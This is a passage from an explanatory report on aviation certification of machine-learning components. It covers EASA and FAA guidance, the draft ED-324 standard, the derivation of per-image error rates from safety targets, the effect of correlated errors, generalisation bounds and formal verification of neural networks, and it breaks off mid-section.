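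EASA sets out the steps in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024). At Level 1, AI assists a person, for example by drawing the runway's outline on a display. At Level 2, it works with people and may act under their supervision. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human involvement during the operation. These levels describe how work is divided between people and AI. They are separate from the development assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause.

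Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The developer first specifies, trains and verifies a model, then implements it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again. The developer can return to earlier steps at many points, for example to collect more images if the model performs poorly in rain.

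### Requirements and the operational design domain

The developer writes a plan for learning assurance, then the constituent's requirements. The requirements cover its function, safety, security and interfaces, how it will detect unfamiliar inputs, and how it will record data in service.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning constituent. The ODD adds parameters that matter to the network, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter can depend on another. The network might have to find a runway at five kilometres in clear air but only at two kilometres in haze. The ODD is usually the same as the system's domain or narrower, but a developer may widen a range to improve performance, perhaps by including slightly steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly.

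Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies. An omission is hard to catch later because the developer uses the same list to plan both the data and the tests. If nobody lists the angle of the sun, the developer may collect no images with low sun shining into the lens, and the tests will not reveal the gap.

Learning assurance also produces derived requirements, which the developer must pass to the safety engineers, as with conventional software. For example, a camera might record images 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, which the software shrinks to 500 pixels wide to save processing time. At five kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 31 pixels in the original image but only about four after shrinking. Shrinking the images therefore limits the distance at which the system can give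 guidance.

### Collecting and labelling the data

Before collecting images, the developer writes data quality requirements. These specify the accuracy, resolution and origin of the data, the quality of the labels, and how the data will be protected against corruption. The data must also be valid for the period when the component will be used, since images taken before an airport changed its runway lighting may no longer be relevant.

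EASA lets developers fill gaps in their data by altering real images or adding synthetic ones. Both methods can introduce errors. Flipping an image left to right mirrors the runway number, and a simulator's fog may not scatter light as real fog does.

People or software then label the images according to written rules. If another company does the labelling, the developer must set quality requirements for the work. Small labelling errors can matter a great deal at long range. If a runway is four pixels wide in the image, misplacing one edge by a pixel changes its apparent width by a quarter. The developer must also document how it cleans and prepares the images, because the aircraft's software has to prepare camera images in a matching way.

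### Showing that the data are complete and representative

A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if its conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation. An ODD with 20 airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, five distance bands and three approach-angle bands would have 4,800 combinations, so a set of 10,000 images would average about two per combination. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 1% in every combination, a developer would need 300 independent images of each without a miss, or 1.44 million in total.

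Developers can cover fewer combinations, for example only every pair of values, which takes at least 100 images because there are 100 pairs of airport and distance. But the set might include rain at dusk, dusk at a certain airport and rain at that airport, without including rain at dusk there. Someone who knows about flying and cameras has to judge which combinations matter.

Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. A developer may need many foggy images to test the network in fog, even if fog is rare in service. If the network misses 1% of runways in clear images and 20% in foggy ones, it would miss 10.5% in a test set that is half foggy. In service, it would miss about 2% if 5% of images are foggy. If the developer knows how often each condition occurs, they can resolve the conflict by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by those frequencies.

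EASA commissioned research on these problems under the name Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The safety consultancy Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete means of compliance, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report. EASA (2026) lists their subjects as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, and describes these as central to making AI assurance practicable. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, addresses the preceding step with a method for specifying the ODD within EASA's process. This work and MLEAP depend on each other, because a data set can be complete only in relation to a list of parameters.

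### Keeping the data sets apart

The developer divides the data into a training set for adjusting the network's parameters, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for measuring the final version's performance. Elsewhere in aircraft development, "validation" instead means checking that the requirements are the right ones.

EASA expects strict independence between the data sets for more critical uses but may accept some shared data for less critical ones. Developers commonly lose independence by accident when they assign individual images to sets at random. Neighbouring frames from one approach look almost the same, so the test set would contain near-copies of training images. Putting each whole approach into a single set avoids this. Reserving some airports entirely for the test set is stricter and shows whether the network can handle runways that were not in its training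 data.

### Training and verifying the model

The developer records the network's structure and the software, settings and data used to train each version. Training usually starts from random values, so a second run on the same images can produce a network with a similar average error but different mistakes. With an exact record, the developer can show that the test results belong to the version that will fly.

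A developer that wants credit for the training process must qualify the training tools, which means showing that they are reliable enough for the purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers developers to rely on these tools as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, frozen model. Developers therefore have to produce most of their evidence through verification.

EASA asks for suitable performance measures, tests on independent data, resistance to small changes in the input, and a numerical limit on the generalisation error. For a network that gets each image either right or wrong, a standard statistical limit is

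E ≤ Ê + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where E is the generalisation error, Ê is the measured error on n images, M is the number of networks from which the developer chose, and 1 − δ is the level of confidence. The formula assumes independent images drawn from the conditions of use.

Suppose a single finished network makes mistakes on 2% of 10,000 test images. With M = 1, its true error rate is at most about 3.2% with 95% confidence. If the developer had reused those images to pick this network as the best of 100 versions, M would be 100 and the limit would rise to about 4%.

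The same formula gives nothing useful for the training images, because training in effect chooses among all the networks that the parameters allow. With a million parameters that can each take 256 values, ln M is about 5.5 million, so even with 100,000 training images the last term is more than 500%. Researchers have found tighter limits for some networks, but a fresh test set remains the simplest way to get a meaningful figure. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

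### Moving the model to the aircraft and watching it in service

Developers train networks on powerful computers and often have to simplify them for the aircraft's processor. They may round each parameter to one of 256 evenly spaced values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, rounding can shift each by up to 0.004. One such shift hardly matters, but a million of them may change where the network places a runway's corners or make it miss an object it had only weakly detected. EASA wants the developer to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

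DO-178C testing can confirm that the program matches its description of the network, but not that the description matches the network the developer trained. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must check this at a higher level, after integrating the model into the wider software or system. For the runway camera, they could run the same test images through the trained network and the integrated program, compare the results, and then check the timing on the aircraft's processor. A later change of processor would require an impact analysis, and the earlier approval would not automatically carry over.

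Once the system is in service, the developer uses recorded data to look for what EASA calls model drift. Despite the name, the change is in the operating conditions and not in the frozen network, for example when an airport repaints its markings or an airline adds a snowy destination. Recording only the images that trigger a warning would miss the most dangerous errors, in which the system detects a plausible but false runway and gives no warning. The developer therefore also needs recordings of ordinary approaches and an independent measurement of the aircraft's position to compare them with.

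### The draft standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are turning these ideas into a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. In preparation for it, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards with the drafting committee's draft list of learning assurance objectives. Only three standards covered more than half of the list. This supports the case for a new standard, although the committee wrote the list itself.

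The draft adds a machine-learning layer between the system and its software and hardware. At this layer, engineers treat the machine-learning constituent as a single unit. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that this unit can take two forms. It can contain several items, such as the runway camera's network running on its own chip and a separate program that prepares the images. It can also be part of one item, such as a single program that contains both the network and ordinary navigation code. In either case, DO-178C and DO-254 still govern the software and hardware.

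The first issue covers only models that developers train by supervised learning before use and then freeze. It leaves out information security and human factors, and it goes no higher than development assurance level C or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. The committee says it set this limit to protect against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

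The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from SAE International's first ballot. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still counted it among almost 150 standards under development. Before the working group's meeting on 7 December 2026, EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The target for the supporting report on use cases had moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. The level C ceiling appears in the August 2025 draft, and the committee can still change it before publication.

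### What the ceiling excludes

Levels A and B usually apply to components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A runway outline that pilots can easily do without would fit under the ceiling. Guidance that pilots follow in cloud might also fit, if a wrong position would reduce safety margins significantly but the crew could detect it and recover. A camera that guides the autopilot to touchdown in fog, with nothing to check it, would exceed the ceiling.

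Engineers can sometimes lower a component's level by adding independent protection. If a level A cross-check can stop a false position on its own, conventional rules may allow level C for the camera channel beside it. EASA is cautious about extending this to learned components. Its concept paper excludes constituents with level A or B items, and Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a network gets no reduction simply for being part of a larger system. An applicant proposing a level C network for automatic landing would first have to agree with the authority on how much credit to give the cross-check.

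The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) suggests that level D may be appropriate on small drones even for systems whose failure could cause loss of control. A network might therefore be eligible to steer a small drone under the standard's ceiling, which rules out using one to steer an airliner.

### Europe's route from guidance to rules

EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to an individual project through special conditions and similar documents, although the paper itself is not law. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

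EASA is moving towards binding rules because of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 amends Europe's basic aviation law so that these requirements apply to aviation through aviation's own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to ground handling.

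On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says that the proposal covers both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. It is therefore broader than the first issue of ED-324. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the regulatory team at CAE, a maker of flight simulators, sees the proposal as a new framework of technology-independent requirements rather than an amendment to each sector's rules.

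Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is meant to adapt the general framework to individual fields such as aircraft design. Until then, the developer of a runway camera has a proposed set of general requirements but no final rule connecting them to an aircraft's approval.

EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and opened it to comments for ten weeks. The proposed issue extends the guidance to Level 3 automation, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward).

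### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA starts with individual projects and plans to write general guidance from what it learns. For each project, it records the special questions and the agreed method in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace followed this process for its network that suggests cruising altitudes. It gave the agency a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The resulting method applies to several equipment approvals. Although the network was only one component of the software, the FAA did not relax its demands.

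In its roadmap, the FAA says that the trained model is a mathematical function and that assuring it needs new methods, but that turning the function into software and hardware is "entirely traditional". The agency also sees promise in the Overarching Properties, and calls one of them, innocuity (the absence of unacceptable side effects), the largest challenge for AI.

The roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts of any kind on 28 September 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work between 2021 and 2024, evaluates methods for verifying airborne machine learning. In 2024 the FAA thought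 internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

The FAA also objects to the substance of ED-324. It thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the last column of the table below applies them to the runway camera.

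| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Runway corners lie within two pixels of the labels on average |
| Behaviour | Outputs both inside and outside the ODD | The network reports no runway over open sea |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | It misses the runway in at most 2% of images |
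| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 2% figure holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | A 1% change in brightness moves the corners by less than a pixel |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | The data include every listed airport and distance |

This dispute is central to the software assurance analogy. Learning assurance extends evidence about development to data and training, while the FAA's list relies much more on measuring the finished product. EASA's objectives for performance and generalisation also require measurements, so one set of tests could serve both agencies. A poor network would fail the FAA's test however good the developer's records were, as it should. But even with good measurements, a developer who kept careless records would have trouble showing that the test images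 were independent, which the measurements depend on.

### Disputes over cost, benefit and the ceiling

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to pay for this evidence. They warn that if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a common process, manufacturers will have to duplicate certification work, and the cost would probably keep machine learning off aircraft. They want both agencies to recognise ED-324, accept each other's findings under the existing bilateral agreement and run joint trial projects. The agencies have promised to cooperate, but their timetables differ. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for the rules the AI Act requires. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* warns that regulators who move too quickly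 may create rules that are impossible to harmonise.

The association, which represents American manufacturers, also wants regulators to assess the whole system rather than the model itself. It argues that a system containing a neural network should face the same safety requirements as a conventional system with the same risk, and that existing certification is largely suitable for frozen models. An industry specialist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* similarly says that pilots care whether a function works, not whether a neural network performs it.

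The argument is convincing about safety targets, since passengers should face no greater risk from one technology than from another. It is weaker about the evidence needed to show that a system meets them. Authorities have never accepted critical conventional software on its behaviour alone. They also rely on a traceable design, which a neural network cannot supply. The FAA otherwise shares the association's preference for existing rules, but it concluded in its roadmap that current software and hardware guidance is "not adequate to address learned AI implementations".

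Learning assurance is expected to make aircraft safer, but this has not yet been shown. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) quotes EASA's forecast that its proposal "should significantly reduce the operational safety risks" of high-risk AI. DO-178C's safety benefit is also unproven in principle, but that standard has decades of good service behind it. Learning assurance has no such record, and low-risk uses will build one slowly because their failures seldom do visible harm. EASA responds by asking for evidence in proportion to each function's risk.

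For manufacturers, the level C ceiling is the clearest case of unequal treatment. A conventional program that found runways could in principle reach level A, while a network with a better measured record could not go beyond C. The rule may also delay uses with a large safety benefit, such as guidance for crews who have lost GPS near the ground. The committee replies that the technology is too new in aviation, and it plans to cover more techniques in a second issue.

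The limits of testing are another reason for stopping at level C, although the committee does not cite them. A large test programme can demonstrate the failure rate allowed for major failure conditions, which usually correspond to level C, but demonstrating the rate allowed for hazardous conditions takes a hundred times as many hours. The ceiling is therefore close to the point where testing becomes impractical and an authority would have to trust the development process for the rest.

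The ceiling could also be too lax, because it depends on the hazard assessment. If a learned function's failure is graded as major, as Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS, the function would usually receive level C and be eligible under the draft standard. Boeing's grading was optimistic about pilots, and assessors could easily be as optimistic about perception components by assuming that pilots will notice a false runway.

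## From a safety target to a permitted error rate per image

In its guidance, EASA asks developers to specify how well a network must perform, but Pai points out that it does not explain how to derive the required performance from the aircraft's safety targets. In his 2025 paper, he derives it for the system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, starting from a probability per flight hour and ending with the percentage of images in which the network may miss a sign.

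### The learned component's share

The system is an emergency braking aid that alerts the crew and can also apply the brakes by itself. Pai considers only the alerts, so the failure conditions are minor and the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

He takes his figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same system. The limit allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ over an average four-hour flight. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to the learned component missing a sign. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, which halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this the limit per taxi operation, but in effect it applies to each sign, so the component may miss one sign in 5,000.

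Pai also corrects the fault tree. The earlier study treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function and counted only false alerts as malfunctions. But the network can miss a sign while all the equipment works, so Pai moves missed signs to the malfunction branch. The numbers stay the same because both failure conditions are minor. In a more critical system, the correction could change the target, since engineers may grade a hidden malfunction more severely than a loss the crew can see.

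### Six images out of twelve

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres. A pilot who takes three seconds to react travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign, enough for twelve images at ten a second.

The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

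P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. (The exponent in Pai's printed version is n − 1, which should be n − i.) The formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the target, when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to 5 × 10⁻⁵. On this reasoning, a network that misses the sign in one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

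The permitted error rate per image depends heavily on the number of detections required. The table below also shows how requiring fewer detections raises the chance of reporting a sign that isn't there, assuming that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none and that these errors are independent.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | False confirmations |
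|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | One in 5,400 sets of twelve images |
| 6 | 0.124 | One in 90,000 |
| 7 | 0.08 | One in 2 million |

Pai considers only cases where a sign is present, and he acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. A developer could relax the miss-rate requirement by lowering the threshold to five, and the derivation would not account for the extra false alerts.

Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen a threshold of five and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. A Poisson distribution suits a large number of trials with a small chance of a miss in each. Here it gives some probability to a thirteenth miss, which is impossible with only twelve images. Under the binomial formula, a rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five would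 miss one sign in 2,500, twice as many as the target allows. Most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the lower threshold, and the rest comes from using the Poisson distribution.

Pai also requires that the proportion of misses in a set of twelve images be no more than 0.187, the average for a network with a 0.1 miss rate plus one standard deviation. Three misses out of twelve exceed this limit, though the software would still confirm the sign. A network that exactly met the 0.1 requirement would exceed the limit in about 11% of sets, so the limit can serve as a warning level in testing but not as a condition that every set must meet.

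### How many images the test needs

The per-image miss rate is also the network's generalisation error, if each wrong answer counts as one and each right answer as zero. This lets Pai use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, to work out how many test images are needed. To keep the probability below δ that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε, the number of independent images n must satisfy

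n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The network's true miss rate must not exceed 0.124, and its measured miss rate must not exceed 0.1. Pai sets the tolerance ε to half the difference, 0.012, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. If the measured rate is exactly 0.1 and is within ε of the true rate, the true rate is at most 0.112, and the system misses about one sign in 10,000.

Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, but there is no strong reason to do so, because δ is the chance of a misleading test, not of missing a sign. At 95% confidence, the number of images needed falls to about 12,800. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, since it holds for any distribution of errors. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, needs only about 6,800 images with his original δ. The tolerance matters more than the choice of δ or method, because halving it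 quadruples the number of images.

All these figures assume that the images are a random sample of what the camera will see. Goldman and Tsotsos describe the usual practice as quota sampling, in which the collectors decide how many images of each kind they want and fill each quota with whatever they find. Quota sampling gives reliable estimates only under conditions that are hard to prove, including a nearly random choice of images within each group. A developer who gathers 5,000 images of signs in rain, all from one wet week at one airport, has met the quota, but those images are not a random sample of rainy conditions.

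The images must also be independent, and even a large test set may contain few independent trials. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, tested a runway detector for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their 3,488 test images came from only nine flights. They kept each landing sequence whole when they divided the data, but this does not make images from the same flight independent. If each flight counts as one trial, nine flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 28%, with 95% confidence, whereas their requirement was 10⁻⁴ per approach.

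### When misses come together

Independence matters even more when the system combines twelve images into one decision. The camera takes the twelve images within about 1.2 seconds, so glare that hides the sign in the first image probably hides it in the rest.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. The system then fails as often as the network does on a single image, so a miss rate of 0.1 gives a failure rate of 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

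Real images fall between this case and full independence. The table below uses a beta-binomial distribution, in which the miss rate varies from one encounter with a sign to the next but averages 0.1. A correlation of 0 means that misses within an encounter are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that all twelve images give the same result.

| Correlation between images | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the target |
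|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of little more than 0.01 uses up Pai's margin, and an ordinary network can exceed that. Suppose the sun is low in one encounter in 100, and the network then misses the sign in half of the images. In the other 99, it misses the sign in 9.6% of images, so its average is still 10% and it passes the per-image test. But the system misses about one sign in 256, nearly 20 times the target rate, and almost all of these failures happen in low sun.

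Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so his formula's assumption does not hold. He replies that he uses the formula to set requirements, not to verify them. The developer must test the finished component on realistic, correlated images against every requirement, including the original limit of one missed sign in 5,000. He also argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, and that random failures are a tolerable worst case because systematic behaviour that meets the requirements will do at least as well.

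The first part of this reply is sound, because a developer needs a figure to aim for long before there is a complete system to test, and 0.1 is reasonable. If the developer later tests whole encounters against the original target, those tests can reveal a failure to meet it even if errors are correlated.

The second part is wrong for the per-image requirement. A network can have a miss rate of 0.1 and still fail 500 times too often, so meeting the requirement guarantees the target only if the images are independent. The requirement is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 but would always supply the six detections that the software needs. The average miss rate does not measure how the misses are grouped, and the safety of the system depends on that grouping. Developers could add a requirement that limits the correlation, but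 they would need recordings of many separate encounters to measure it.

With such recordings, developers can test the system directly. If it misses no signs in 15,000 encounters, the rule for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence that it meets the target. That is fewer than the 26,393 independent images needed to check the per-image rate, and the test requires no assumption about correlation within an encounter. But a good system can easily fail. One that misses one sign per 20,000 encounters on average, four times better than the target, has only a 47% chance of passing. Developers who allow for a few misses need a longer test.

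### Stricter targets

The same network may be used in more dangerous roles. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, assigns levels to three versions of an airport-sign reader. A version that only informs the pilot gets level D. One that can also make emergency stops, which the pilot can override, gets level C, and one that supports fully autonomous ground operations gets level A or B.

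The table below repeats the calculations for stricter targets. The threshold stays at six detections out of twelve, the learned component gets the same share of each limit, and Pai's margins scale in proportion, with δ at 0.001. The last two columns cover the direct test at 95% confidence, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each make four flights a day and pass two signs per flight.

| Severity | Target per sign | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Test images by Hoeffding's inequality | Encounters without a miss | Time for the fleet |
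|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 | 26,000 | 15,000 | 19 days |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 107,000 | 1.5 million | 5 years |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 | 416,000 | 150 million | 510 years |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 | 1.6 million | 15 billion | 51,000 years |

The per-image test looks feasible in every row. A target 100 times stricter needs about four times as many images, because halving the miss rate makes seven independent misses roughly 128 times rarer. A network that misses one image in 63 could apparently meet the target for a catastrophic failure condition.

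That result depends entirely on independence. At a correlation of 0.01, which is just low enough to meet the minor target, the system in the bottom row would miss signs more than 200 times as often as its target allows. To rely on the per-image test for that system, a developer would have to show a far smaller correlation, which nobody can expect from images taken a tenth of a second apart. The direct test doesn't assume independence, but it is already very demanding for a major failure condition and infeasible for a hazardous one. In practice, the method works for minor failure conditions and, with a large programme of recorded operations, perhaps for major ones.

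Leaving more time between images or adding a second sensor that fails for different reasons can reduce the correlation, but collecting more test images cannot. Pai chose a single-channel design, in which any failed element disables the whole function, because it leads to the most conservative requirements.

### Estimating reliability from the network up

Pai works down from the safety target to the network. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues start with a trained network and estimate the probability that it will misclassify the next random input in use. This is the same quantity as Pai's failure probability.

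They divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input will fall in it, and the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong. The first set of figures is the operational profile, and the second measures local robustness, which is how well the network copes with small disturbances around a given input. The overall probability of a wrong answer is

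λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

An ordinary accuracy test checks only individual sampled inputs, while this method also checks the inputs around each one. Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. Researchers have found that differently labelled images in standard data sets are some distance apart, and Dong and colleagues use that distance to choose the cell size.

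In the simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and 62,500 cells cover all the possibilities. The estimated error probability is 0.49%. Treating every cell as equally likely would have given 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises the estimate because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

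However, the network got 1.8% of the separate test points wrong. If those points represent the conditions of use, as the method assumes, the test error should be close to 0.49%, because both figures estimate the same probability. One possible reason for the gap is how Dong and colleagues label cells that contain no data. They take a vote among the network's own predictions, assuming that the network is usually right. If it is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote produces the wrong label and the method counts the errors as correct answers. They concede that this assumption is strong for a network that fails across whole regions.

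A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, far too many to divide into cells. In a case study of an underwater inspection vehicle, Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test a random selection of small regions around the images. The result depends on the compression and on seven stated assumptions, including that inputs are evenly spread within a cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent.

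Improving one part of the estimate can worsen the other. For a ground robot that reads traffic signs, the researchers trained one network normally and another to resist small disturbances in its input. The second network's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the first. They warn that a loss of this size can make a network less reliable overall. Dong and colleagues summarise reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness. Pai instead suggests splitting the permitted error rate into two shares that add up to the total, one for disturbed inputs and one for unfamiliar ones, but he leaves this for future work.

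Durand and colleagues also work upwards, but they sample flying conditions instead of small regions around images. They run the runway detector on simulated images at chosen distances and approach angles, fit a simple model of where it fails, and weight each region by how often an aircraft would be there. After 33 rounds, they estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times their requirement. They stopped early on purpose to illustrate what a developer could do next, such as switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well.

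Neither method solves the problem of correlated errors. Dong and colleagues define their measure for inputs that are independent of each other. Durand and colleagues estimate the chance of failure at a random point on an approach and compare it with a limit for the whole approach, which contains many such points. Both methods still need a step like Pai's to get from errors on single images to a failure of the function, and that step requires knowing how errors cluster.

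For a permitted miss rate of 0.1, the bottom-up methods add little to a plain test, because errors are frequent enough to count directly. They could be more useful at very low error rates, where a test set might contain no errors. But the estimate would depend mainly on the assumptions about labels, cells and simulated images, with few observed errors to check it against.

### Why learning theory gives no shortcut

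A developer could do without a separate test set if the error on the training images were enough to limit the true error. Counting all the networks that training could produce gives no useful limit of this kind, and the classic generalisation bound from learning theory does little better. Instead of counting networks, it uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a family of functions can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

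E ≤ Ê + √[(d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

where E is the true error and Ê is the error on n training images. A larger d means a more flexible family, which could fit the training images by memorising them.

For neural networks, d is typically at least of the same order as the number of parameters. If d is one million, reducing the last term to Pai's tolerance of 0.012 requires about 91 billion independent training images. Even if d were 1,000, it would require 91 million. With a d of one million, the formula gives no limit for 26,393 images, because it holds only when n is at least as large as d.

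The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every function in the family and every possible distribution of inputs. It must cover a network that has memorised its training images and guesses at everything else, even if training rarely produces one. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992) reports that networks trained on simple functions in some cases generalised significantly better than the bound implied. The gap between the bound and actual performance is more striking for modern networks. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo call the small difference between large networks' training and test results a paradox.

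Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem only because the developer has finished the network before testing it. Pai suggests using the same calculation to set the size of the training set, but the figure of 26,393 holds only for images that were not used to develop the network.

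## Checking the inside of a trained network

Tests on fresh images measure how often a network fails, but they reveal little about what it has learned or how it would handle an untested image. Engineers get some of that knowledge about conventional software from design reviews and structural coverage. For neural networks, researchers have looked to mathematical proof, counts of active neurons, and interpretability (the study of what a network's internal values represent) as substitutes.

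### Proving that an output cannot change

Formal verification proves that a program has a property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Researchers choose an image x₀ and a small distance ε, and try to prove that

class(x) = class(x₀) for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual 256-level scale. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, far too many to test.

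A verification tool instead calculates limits on the values that each neuron can take. Suppose a small network has an input x, a change in brightness, that lies between −1 and 1. Two neurons calculate h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the network reports a runway if y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation gives y ≥ −0.5, which doesn't show whether y is always positive. This limit is lower than any value y can reach, because the two neurons can never both equal 1.

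Linear bound propagation avoids this by using a straight line as the upper bound on each neuron's output, with h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, x cancels out, which gives y ≥ 0.5. The network therefore reports a runway for every x in the range.

In a larger network, the straight lines may be too loose to prove the property. The tool then uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose sum could fall on either side of zero, treats the two cases separately and calculates tighter limits for each. The tool stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons could produce about a billion, and tools sometimes run out of time.

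Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on shared sets of queries, each with a time limit. The best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

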